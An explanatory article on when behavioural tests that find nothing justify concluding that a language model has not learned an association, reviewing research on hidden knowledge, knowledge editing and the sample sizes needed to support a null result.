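# When behavioural tests find nothing: inferring that a language model has not learned an association

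## What does it mean to infer that an association was not learned?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It calculates these probabilities using a fixed set of numbers called weights, of which large models have many billions. Training sets the weights by running through an enormous body of text and adjusting them a little at a time, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Whatever the model retains of its training text is in the weights, but no one can simply look it up there.

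People mostly test whether training linked one thing to another, such as a person to a town, by asking the model. If the model names the town, that is strong evidence that it learned the link. If the town never comes up, even after many questions, testers would like to conclude that the model did not learn the link, but that conclusion is harder to justify.

### Prompts, samples and weights

A prompt is the text that a tester gives the model. The program usually produces an answer by sampling, which means it draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so testers often ask the same question many times.

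An answer can have a real but small probability and never turn up in the draws. Where a tester has access to the probabilities themselves, there is a way round this. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products are tiny, so people work with the logarithm:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt, token₁ … tokenᵢ₋₁)

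This is the answer's log-probability, and a tester can read it even if the model never produces the answer.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller body of text. The weight difference is the new weights minus the old ones, which Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) write as θ^ft − θ^pre in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. It includes every change made by fine-tuning, even changes in style and format unrelated to any particular fact, so a signal found in it needs to be compared with control fine-tunes.

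A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) update is a weight difference with few trained parameters. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training learns only an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the change has a low rank r. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) used r = 16 to write invented facts, one after another, into open models with four and eight billion weights.

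### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose someone fine-tunes a model on texts that say, in various wordings, that Mira Voss lives in a town named Kelling. Testers then write 40 paraphrases of one direct question ("Which town does Mira Voss live in?", "Where is Mira Voss's home?" and so on) and sample 25 answers to each. None of the 1,000 answers mentions Kelling.

A behavioural probe is one of the 40 prompts with its sampling settings and scoring rule, and the battery is all 40 probes. The result is a behavioural null if the battery finds no more evidence of the link in the model than in a reference model, such as the same model before fine-tuning. The comparison is needed because models can guess. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model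 may have retained the author's birthplace, or it may only be guessing from a Swedish-sounding name. The reference model hardly matters with zero mentions in 1,000, but it would matter with three.

### Four things that people call learning

"The model learned that Mira Voss lives in Kelling" can mean at least four things:

- Exposure: the two names appeared together in the training text.
- Co-occurrence: after training, the words "Mira Voss" raise the probability of "Kelling" in the text that follows.
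- A stored fact: the weights hold the link in a form that other tasks can use, such as naming a resident of Kelling or working out which of two people lives further north.
- A stated link: asked where Mira Voss lives, the model answers "Kelling".

For interpreting a null result, an association is a learned link between two particular items that makes one more likely given the other in the model's computation. A learned co-occurrence and a stored fact both qualify. Exposure does not, because it describes the training data. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite of tools for tracing what models learn back to their training text, reports that the co-occurrence of subject and answer in that text correlates with performance on related questions. Exposure is therefore a reason to expect an association, but it does not show that the model learned one. A model's stating the link is evidence of an association, but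 it is disputed whether its failure to do so is evidence that it learned none.

The word "particular" in the definition also matters, because training can make a word a more likely answer to unrelated questions. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that was trained on a single text with "vermilion" as the key word and afterwards gave vermilion as the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand. If fine-tuning made Kelling a more likely answer to any question about anybody's town, the model would have changed, but the change would not be a link between Kelling and Mira Voss.

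The line between co-occurrence and a stored fact comes, in this form, from Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They invented 20 pairs of facts about countries, capitals and animals: the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. They then wrote two sets of training texts. The Narrative texts state each fact outright in ten different templates. The Referencing texts never do. They give several cities a colour each, the right one among them, and then say which colour the capital of Andoria has, so that the right city appears alongside the country no more often than the decoys. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each set and computed two ratios:

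comparison ratio = P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(another city | the same words)

negation ratio = P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

After Narrative training the comparison ratio was high and the negation ratio close to 1. The models favoured Copperton over other cities, and went on favouring it when the sentence said "not". After Referencing training both ratios were clearly above 1. Harder questions separated the two kinds of training as well. For LLaMA 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with five worked examples in the prompt, the accuracies in per cent were these:

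| Task | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question (which city has the lion?) | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Indirect reasoning (which animal is faster?) | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two facts combined | 38.8 | 92.5 |

They also reset the weight difference to zero layer by layer. In the Narrative models, the direct answers depended on the middle layers and the multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of the layers. This suggests that the same sentence left two separate traces.

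The Narrative models did have some usable knowledge, since 58.2% is well above the 25% expected by chance with four options. Zhang and colleagues also describe factual links that the models learned weakly. The gap was smaller on MQuAKE-T, a set of real recent facts. Accuracy on questions that combine facts was 27.4% before any fine-tuning, 61.3% after fine-tuning on ordinary training text, and 74.6% after fine-tuning on the Referencing kind.

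The negation ratio looks like a less reliable basis for the distinction than it did in 2024. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models repeat the same answer under negation in 37–71% of cases, for instance answering Madrid when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. A model that does this may know the fact about Madrid but handle "not" poorly. However, the Referencing models passed the test, so an inability to handle negation can't fully explain poor results. The ratio also uses probabilities, which reflect negation more than the models' answers do. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models often give the wrong answer to a negated prompt even though their internal scores shift in the right direction.

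The reasoning tasks have a similar weakness. *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions, found that when a model answered every step correctly when asked each one separately, it still got the combined question right only about 60% of the time if it had to answer directly. A wrong answer to a reasoning question is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

Repeated pairing alone can also produce more of what looks like inference than the 2024 account would suggest. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on fictitious people. They gave each person an attribute, such as a city, but gave only a fifth of them the property paired with it. The models extended the property to the others, both for sensible pairs (lives in Paris, speaks French) and, somewhat less strongly, for arbitrary ones such as a profession and a colour.

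The result hardest to reconcile with the idea that a model stores a fact once, for use in every format, comes from Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They followed 230 facts through the training of an open model and tested each in six formats. If one stored fact served every format, a fact the model could retrieve in one format should have been retrievable in any other format the model had already mastered. In 47.9% of the cases that could test this, it was not. Being able to recall a fact also differs from being able to use it in further learning. According to *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), whether a model can build new facts on an old one depends less on whether it can recall the old one than on how simply the old one can be read off its internal state.

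It seems best to treat "co-occurrence" and "stored fact" as the ends of a range. Links closer to the stored-fact end can be used in more tasks. Concluding from a null result that the model did not learn the association means ruling out the whole range, including a purely statistical tendency for one name to make the other more likely, which no reasoning question would reveal.

### The inference and its first premise

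The testers' argument about Mira Voss runs as follows.

1. If the association were present, the battery would probably have shown it.
2. The battery did not show it.
3. So the association is probably absent.

Logic textbooks call this pattern the argument from ignorance and often list it as a fallacy. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton disagrees about many such cases, including negative test results in chemistry. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) summarises his view that these arguments are respectable because they also rest on positive knowledge, namely a conditional premise (here, premise 1) about what would have happened if the thing had been there.

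Premise 2 is a count that anyone with the 1,000 answers can check. Premise 1 is a claim about how models that have learned the association behave under this battery. The null result from the model under test cannot support premise 1, because we need premise 1 to interpret that result. Another 5,000 answers to the same questions would make the count more impressive, but they would support premise 1 only if the original sample was too small to reveal such an association.

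In terms of probability, let sensitivity be the chance that the battery detects an association that is present. Then

odds of presence after the null = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / P(null | association absent)

If the comparison with the reference model is sound, the denominator is close to 1, because a model without the association will rarely show more of it than the reference does. The ratio is then roughly 1 − sensitivity, so a null result all but rules out the association when sensitivity is near 1 and barely changes the odds when it is near 0. An essay on the site Read the Sequences makes the general point that a missing observation counts more strongly against a cause the more likely that cause was to produce it. Using this kind of ratio to measure evidence is a choice, as the philosopher Elliott Sober notes in a 2009 paper, and other measures would need other definitions. The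 conclusion also depends on the starting odds. In the invented case, the testers know that the texts were in the fine-tuning data, so they can hardly start by assuming that the association is unlikely.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, calls this account of absence of evidence the Probabilistic View. He objects that it cannot make sense of the sciences of the deep past, where researchers appeal to missing evidence although they never had much hope of finding any. On his alternative, such an appeal is useful because it gives researchers a scaffold for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. This is good advice for model testers, whose auxiliary hypothesis is that their test battery can detect a learned association. Unlike geologists, testers can plant an association in a copy of the model and measure how often the same battery detects it in this positive control,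 so they have little excuse for assuming that the battery is sensitive.

### What else produces a null

Premise 1 can fail in several ways, and each leaves the testers with the same 1,000 answers.

There may be too few observations to detect an association. Fine-tuning may have raised the probability of "Kelling" from almost zero to a value that is still very small. This counts as an association by the definition above, but 1,000 draws can miss it. A statistical bound shows how low a rate the draws can rule out.

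The testers may have asked the wrong kind of question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a small model on statements of the form "The capital of X is Y", with invented countries and capitals. Given the opening words of the statement, the model completed 99.5% of the facts they tested. Given "- Capital of X:", it completed none, even after four times as much training. A second model was first trained on other facts in five different forms, then trained on the new facts in the same way as the first model. It completed 97.7% of them in the list form. The models had at most 1.5 billion weights, and a large assistant already trained on every sort of question would probably not fail so completely. Still, a tester who used only the list form would have found no evidence of facts that the first model had learned. The 40 questions about Mira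 Voss vary in wording but are all direct questions, so they could miss an association in the same way.

Other training may suppress the answer. For example, a developer might have taught the model to decline questions about where private people live. Suppression can also happen without a deliberate policy. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, then trained them further on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge whether a proposed answer was right declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

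The scoring may also be at fault, because a bad scoring rule lowers the sensitivity of the battery just as a bad question does. O'Neill and colleagues graded the same answers under two rules. The strict rule accepted only the exact conclusion the question asked for, and the lenient rule accepted any answer that contained the relevant fact. For facts that the models had encountered only as a repeated statement, accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under the lenient rule. When Nief and colleagues scored invented film casts, they accepted the right name anywhere among the five most likely next tokens. They did so partly because a name like Robert can begin with "R", "Rob" or "Robert", and a rule that looks for only one of these will miss the others. A search for the string "Kelling" would likewise miss an answer that spelled the town "Keling", or one that reached the length limit just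 before naming it.

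## Can a model hold an association that its answers do not show?

In several experiments, models gave no correct answer about a fact, but another measurement still detected a trace of it. The experiments differ in the other measurement they used and in how hard researchers tried to elicit the answer, so they do not all support the same conclusion.

### Facts that later training pushes out of the answers

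The case most like Mira Voss's comes from O'Neill and colleagues. In their main experiment, they taught the smaller of their two models, Qwen3-4B, 20 invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA update and merged it into the weights before starting the next. In one condition, they trained on a single statement of each fact, repeated in two formats. In the other, they used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They repeated the training with three random seeds (which set the random choices in a training run), so each condition has at most 60 fact-seed pairs.

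After the twentieth fact, the researchers asked again about the first nineteen. The models trained on repeated statements got 1% of the questions right, and the models trained on varied examples got 46% right. To find out whether later training had erased the earlier facts, they also tracked the log-probability of one fixed sentence stating each fact. They expressed it as the share of the original rise that was left at the end:

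retained share = (log P at the end − log P before training) / (log P just after learning − log P before training)

For 54 fact-seed pairs in the repeated-statement condition, the model failed every question that the researchers had kept out of training. The median retained share for these pairs was 69%. In the varied condition, the model failed every such question for only three pairs.

The 69% is a share of the rise in log-probability, so it doesn't mean that the sentence kept 69% of its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises a sentence's natural log-probability from −60 to −10 and later training lowers it to −25.5. The sentence has kept 69% of the rise and is about 10¹⁵ times more probable than it was at the start. But its probability is still only about one in a hundred billion, so no realistic number of samples would contain it.

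Of the 327 wrong answers for the 54 pairs, 225 contained something from a fact that the model had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues think that the model may have lost access to the earlier facts without losing the facts themselves. General damage to the model is another possible explanation, because scores on a mix of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions also fell during the sequence, from 81.0% to 62.3%. However, when the researchers put the learned facts back into the prompt, the models answered 77.4% of the harder questions about them correctly, so they could still use facts they were given. Both of these checks come from models trained on varied examples. The 54 silent pairs come from models trained on repeated statements, which changed the weights more and may have done more damage.

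O'Neill and colleagues are careful about what they claim. Their evidence for lost access comes from the log-probability of a single statement per fact. They neither identified a mechanism nor showed that anyone could recover the forgotten facts, for example from the model's internal state. Most of their facts also contradict what the model had learned before, and fine-tuning may work differently on less surprising facts.

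A further reason for caution is that they report no comparison with a matched false sentence. The sentence about Zorvathine could become more probable because the model has adapted to the name, or to flat statements about invented things, rather than because it links this metal to this temperature. Measuring the probability of the same sentence with a different temperature would distinguish these explanations.

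Second, each null result rests on only about six answers (327 answers for 54 pairs), which the researchers scored by their strict rule. A larger battery of tests with a more lenient rule might well have found associations for some of the 54 pairs.

### Right answers that never come up in 1,000 samples

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled far more heavily, drawing 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with seven to nine billion weights (versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma). They chose questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or an author because these are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer.

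They define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For a given question, take all the correct answers (there may be several wordings), a set of plausible wrong ones, and some method of scoring each answer. Then

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

An external scoring method uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal one can also use the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes on the way to those probabilities. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a clear margin. The trace that O'Neill and colleagues found would not meet this demanding standard, because a log-probability is an external score.

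Gekhman and colleagues tried three external methods. The first two used the probability of the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. For the third, they asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct and measured the probability of "True". Their internal method was a simple classifier, trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states. The classifier had a higher K than all three external methods for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

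In their worked example, they ask Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The correct answer had the higher probability in three of the eight pairs. Gemma got five pairs right when asked to judge each answer, and the classifier got all eight right.

Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best external method, and this is the main reason Llama's gap was so small. Testers can do this without access to hidden states. Some of what looks hidden when a model has to produce an answer can therefore be detected by asking it to judge one instead.

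For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. For 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked this added answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The figure fell to 7.2% when they counted only those cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 0.01.

These two percentages probably include some luck. The Volvo example has only four distinct wrong answers, and a classifier that ranked those and one right answer at random would put the right one first a fifth of the time. How much of the 9% reflects knowledge depends on how many different wrong answers the models usually gave. The 40% gap doesn't have this problem, because random ranking gives an average K of one half no matter how many candidates there are.

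Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording of each question, to save computation, although their definition requires all paraphrases. The result is strong evidence that 1,000 samples from one prompt can miss an answer, but we can't infer from it what 1,000 samples from many different prompts would have missed. They did not test larger models. They also note that one mislabelled answer can turn a perfect ranking into an imperfect one, or the reverse.

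### Facts that researchers tried to replace or delete

Knowledge editing means changing a small part of a model's weights so that the model gives a different answer to a factual prompt. Two widely used methods, ROME and MEMIT, change the weights of one layer or a few neighbouring layers. After a successful edit, the model might complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium", and the usual behavioural tests would show no remaining link to radium.

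Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for traces of the original association in edited models. They trained a mask, a list of positions in the edited weight matrix to set to zero, to make a range of edited models prefer their original answers again. They trained it on 3,000 edits for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT, then applied the same mask to edits not used in training. Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. After masking, they preferred it in 68–82% of the unseen edits, depending on the model and the editing method. The mask set between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer to zero.

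The test on unseen edits makes this persuasive. A mask trained on other facts contains no information about Marie Curie, so the model's renewed preference for radium must come from weights that the edit did not change. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress a fact without overwriting it. On their account, the edit adds a very strong signal, later layers attend to it too strongly, and it outweighs the original answer. When they tried to make new edits with the mask already in place, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

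However, a preference between two answers is fairly weak evidence, because a model with no information about either would choose the original about half the time. This matters most for the types of fact that were not used to train the mask, where the rate was 77% for GPT-2 XL but only 59% for LLaMA-3.2. A restored preference also does not mean that the model would state the fact. Even before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 0.045. By a stricter measure, the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 60–78% of the unseen edits. The experiment covers only ROME and MEMIT. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every layer and may leave less of an old association intact.

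Earlier work had recovered supposedly deleted facts without altering the edited model. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, took 587 facts that the open model GPT-J could state and edited the model, one fact at a time, to answer "dummy" instead. The edits worked almost perfectly on the original prompts. The researchers then tried to produce a list of 20 candidate answers that included the deleted one, reasoning that a private phone number is hardly safe if it appears on a list of 20. They succeeded for up to 38% of the facts by reading candidates from the model's hidden states, and for 29% by rewording the prompt and sampling the model's answers.

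The second figure matters more to anyone relying on questions alone. Rewording a prompt is an ordinary behavioural test, and it recovered answers that the edit had almost completely removed under the original wording. The figures need to be compared with the rate expected from guessing, since a list of 20 can include the right answer by chance when there are few plausible answers, as when the question is which country a city is in.

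Patil and colleagues also designed an edit that removes the answer from the hidden states. It cut the success of the best hidden-state attack from 38% to 2.4%, but rewording the question still elicited the answer 28% of the time. So internal measurements can miss an association too, and may find almost nothing while the model still gives the answer to a slightly different question.

### Text that a model knows by heart

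Editing suppresses a fact that the model could once state. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models that had memorised facts but could never state most of them when asked.

Researchers invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these texts. The models learned the biographies almost word for word, predicting the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. Accuracy was 9.7% when the models had trained on one biography per person, and 96.6% when they had trained on five with different wordings and sentence orders. Larger models, longer training and many fine-tuning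 settings did not fix the low accuracy with one biography per person.

The one partial exception, at 33%, was the birth date, which always came directly after the person's name. Its position suggests why the other details failed. Allen-Zhu and Li tested how early in a biography they could read each detail from the model's hidden states. After training on single biographies, they could predict the employer only about 2% of the time (guessing would have given 1.5%) until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. After training on varied biographies, they could predict it almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared. The first kind of model had apparently learned to associate the employer with the combination of name, birthday, home town and degree, rather than with the name alone.

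Whether the null result from direct questions is a false negative depends on the claim being tested. It is roughly correct to conclude that the model has no link between the name and the employer, but wrong to conclude that the biography left no trace of the employer in the weights. To look for such a trace, testers should give the model the opening of the biography, or something close to it, and let it continue.

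These models were small and trained almost entirely on biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. A commercial assistant's training data includes a huge number of questions and answers, so it is less likely to store facts in a form it can't use to answer questions. It may still do so for a text that appeared in only one version in its training data.

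### Missing facts and failed recall in large models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, applied a similar distinction to 13 models, many of them commercial systems whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played their first gig. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to the fact and had it finish the sentence or answer a question after it. They counted a fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task, and as known if it was right more than half the time on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two of these questions followed the direction of the original text, and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at this club?).

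Two of the strongest models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed the second test for roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately, and for 11–12% when they could write out reasoning first. Failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

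Most models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could pick it from a list. This suggests that the link was available in both directions and that the difficulty was in producing the answer. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. This strengthens the doubt about the 40 paraphrased questions on Mira Voss, since wording may matter least.

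Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models designed for reasoning had encoded but did not directly know, compared with only 5–20% of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve stored facts. They acknowledge that inference could also explain some of the difference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work it out.

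The size of the gap between encoded and known facts depends partly on the researchers' criteria. A model needs to pass either of two tests for a fact to count as encoded, but all four for it to count as known. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four, it would fail at least one of them for 34% of the facts. A model may therefore reliably answer three of the four questions about a fact and still be classed as unable to recall it. The evidence of storage is also behavioural, because the researchers found the facts by questioning GPT-5 in a different way, not by examining its internals. A set of behavioural tests that included the passages would have detected them.

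### Storage or only a raised likelihood

The best evidence that a model has stored a fact is that it produces the right answer, or goes back to preferring it, without being given any information about that fact. This happened when Calderon and colleagues gave models the surrounding passage and when Patil and colleagues reworded their prompts. In both cases, the models had failed earlier because the range of questions was too narrow. It also happened in the masking experiment, but only after the researchers changed the weights. Even a very long list of questions might not have had the same effect.

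Gekhman and colleagues' classifier gives weaker evidence because it scores answers supplied to it. It could give the right spouse or author a high score even if the model doesn't know the fact, for example because the name fits the country and the period. The researchers limited this by choosing relations that are hard to guess, and a perfect ranking over many candidates would be hard to explain by such cues alone. Still, a model may be able to recognise an answer without having an association that would lead it to that answer.

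The 54 silent pairs show only a raised likelihood. This could count as an association, but only if the rise is specific to the pair, which the log-probability of a whole sentence cannot establish. For Mira Voss, testers could compare the log-probability of "Kelling" after "Mira Voss lives in" with the log-probabilities of other towns after the same words, and with that of "Kelling" after other people's names. If "Kelling" were clearly more likely after her name in both comparisons, they would have found an association that did not appear in 1,000 answers.

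### Why there is no general rate of false negatives

The results of O'Neill and colleagues show why these experiments can't provide a single figure for how often a battery misses an association that is present. If every fact they taught was still present at the end, their questions missed at least 90% of the facts in one condition (54 out of at most 60) and about 5% in the other (three out of at most 60). Both conditions used the same model, facts and questions. They differed only in the wording and variety of the training text, which testers often can't control and may not even know.

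The other percentages measure different things. The 9% from Gekhman and colleagues is a share of all questions, including many about facts that the models had probably never learned, so it is not the share of known facts that sampling misses. Patil and colleagues used only facts that GPT-J could already state, then hid them on purpose. Holmov and colleagues also hid facts on purpose with their edits. Both sets of success rates measure how well particular editing methods hide a fact. Facts that a model never learned to state could be easier or harder to find.

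All of these counts also leave out any association that both the questions and the second measurement missed, whether that second measurement was a log-probability, a classifier, a mask or a better prompt. The researchers would have recorded such an association as a fact that the model did not have.

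## How many prompts and samples does a null result need?

The testers who asked about Mira Voss have 1,000 answers, none of which mentions Kelling. To see what this rules out, we first make the simplifying assumption that the answers are independent and that each has the same chance of naming the town.

### What zero hits rule out

Let p be the probability that an answer names Kelling. The chance of getting n answers in a row without a hit is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

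(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. If none of 300 patients reacts badly to a drug, the true rate of bad reactions could still be about 1%.

Solving for n shows that it takes 29 trials without a hit to exclude a rate of 10%, 59 to exclude 5%, and 299 to exclude 1%. If 1,000 independent answers contain no hits, the upper limit on the rate is 0.3%. A model that names Kelling in one answer out of 500 on average would still produce no hits in 1,000 answers about one time in seven.

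This limit bounds the hit rate but does not give the probability that the model lacks the association. Ecologists have the same problem with animals that hide, and *Was it there?* (2005) warns that surveys can never confirm that a species is absent. *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect* (Wintle, Walshe and colleagues) shows how easily people confuse the probability of missing a species that is present with the probability that an undetected species is present. Suppose a surveyor has a 50% chance of finding a species on each visit to a site where it lives. Six visits will all miss it 1.6% of the time. If the species lives at a quarter of similar sites, the probability that it is there after six failed visits is 0.5%. If it lives at three quarters of them, the probability is 4.6%.

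To reach a chosen probability of presence Ψ, starting from a prior probability Ψ′ and a chance p′ of detection per visit, the surveyor needs

n = [log(Ψ / (1 − Ψ)) − log(Ψ′ / (1 − Ψ′))] / log(1 − p′)

visits without a sighting. For an Australian tree frog at the sites that suit it best, Wintle and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence in its absence takes about nine night-time searches, or 18 nights of recording calls, which is a less sensitive method.

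The formula also applies to Mira Voss. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that has learned where she lives names the town in 5% of independent answers. Testers who start with a 50% probability that the model has learned the association need 58 answers, none naming the town, to lower that probability to 5%. Testers who start at 90%, because they know the texts were in the training data, need 101.

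Both figures assume that a learned association always has a hit rate of 5%, and research on animals suggests that this is the weakest part of the calculation. Kery (2002), in *Inferring the absence of a species*, analysed 645 visits to 87 sites in search of three kinds of snake. At sites where smooth snakes were known to live, the chance of seeing one on a visit was 56% in large populations but only 9% in small ones. The chance also varied with the month, and for some species with the habitat or the year. Kery cautiously assumed that a site with no sightings might hold a small population, and calculated that inferring absence takes 12 visits without a sighting for asp vipers, 26 for grass snakes and 34 for smooth snakes.

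These figures are close to the 12, 26 and 32 that the zero-hit formula gives for the same detection rates. Kery describes them as giving a 95% probability that the site is unoccupied. By Wintle and colleagues' reasoning, that is right only if the snake had about a 50% chance of being there before anyone looked.

### Repeated answers to the same prompt

The 1,000 answers about Mira Voss are 25 answers to each of 40 prompts. If the model doesn't mention the town in its first answer to a prompt, it probably won't in its second, so the testers learn less from the second answer than from the first.

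Suppose that any two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ. The average of m independent answers has a variance of σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single answer. When the answers are correlated, every pair of them adds to this, and the variance becomes

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the term in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the total number of answers by it gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 8.2, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 122 independent ones, and the upper limit on the hit rate rises from 0.3% to 2.4%. If each prompt either always works or never does, ρ is 1, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to only 40, and the limit is 7.2%.

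The testers cannot estimate ρ from their own results, because 1,000 misses contain no variation. They need a figure from a model that sometimes gives the answer. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) has the nearest published measurements, from a reanalysis of studies in which researchers repeatedly asked models to recommend brands. In one study, they asked three models 250 different questions, five times each, and differences between model-question combinations made up 83.8% of the variance in the number of brands named. In another, they asked Gemini five versions of a single question about gifts, ten times each, and differences between the versions made up only 6.7%.

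Here is what each value would mean for the 1,000 answers.

| Correlation within a prompt | Equivalent independent answers | Upper limit on the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.067 (five versions of one question) | 383 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 (assumed) | 122 | 2.4% |
| 0.838 (250 different questions) | 47 | 6.1% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% |

The 40 prompts about Mira Voss are paraphrases, so the smaller of the two measured values seems the better guide. But that value is shaky, because it comes from 50 answers and its interval extends down to zero. The data are also counts of brands rather than hits and misses, and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.

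Other evidence suggests that wording can matter a great deal. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites work by Sclar and colleagues on 53 tasks, most of them classification. Changing only a prompt's format moved accuracy by a median of 7.5 percentage points and by as much as 76. But Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rewording on factual recall. Testers who don't know which finding applies to their case should probably quote the limit for ρ = 1, which depends only on the number of prompts.

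Sampling settings also affect the correlation. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so 25 answers to the same prompt will be nearly identical. The hardware and software that run the model may still cause small differences, but repeating the prompt adds almost no information.

### When only a few prompts work

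A correlation is a crude summary of how prompts differ. Suppose that the average hit rate across all possible paraphrases is 1%. This could come about in several ways, and the chance that the testers see no hits in their 1,000 answers depends heavily on which one is true:

- Every paraphrase has a hit rate of 1%. The chance of no hits is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.
- One paraphrase in 50 has a hit rate of 50%, and the rest never work. The testers will miss the association unless one of the productive paraphrases is among their 40, so the chance of no hits is about 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%.
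- One paraphrase in 100 always works, and the rest never do. The chance of no hits is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%.

For a given average hit rate, uneven rates across prompts always make a null result more likely. The remedy is more prompts with fewer answers to each. If the testers drew 1,000 paraphrases at random and took one answer to each, the limit on the average hit rate would again be 0.3%, however uneven the individual rates were.

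Drawing paraphrases at random is the hard part. If testers have a language model rewrite one question 1,000 times, they will get many near-copies, and the result will be little evidence about other kinds of question. A larger sample can't fix that, and testers have to decide separately which kinds of question to include.

Testers who can read the model's probabilities can also estimate what it will do on prompts they haven't tried, by measuring how quickly prompts become rarer as the probability rises and extrapolating. Suppose the town's probability exceeds one in a million for 100 of 1,000 prompts, one in 100,000 for ten, and one in 10,000 for one. Each tenfold increase in the threshold leaves a tenth as many prompts. If this pattern continues, about one prompt in 100,000 will give the town a probability above 1%. A tester with 40 prompts is unlikely to find one, but a company whose model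 answers millions of questions a day could encounter them daily.

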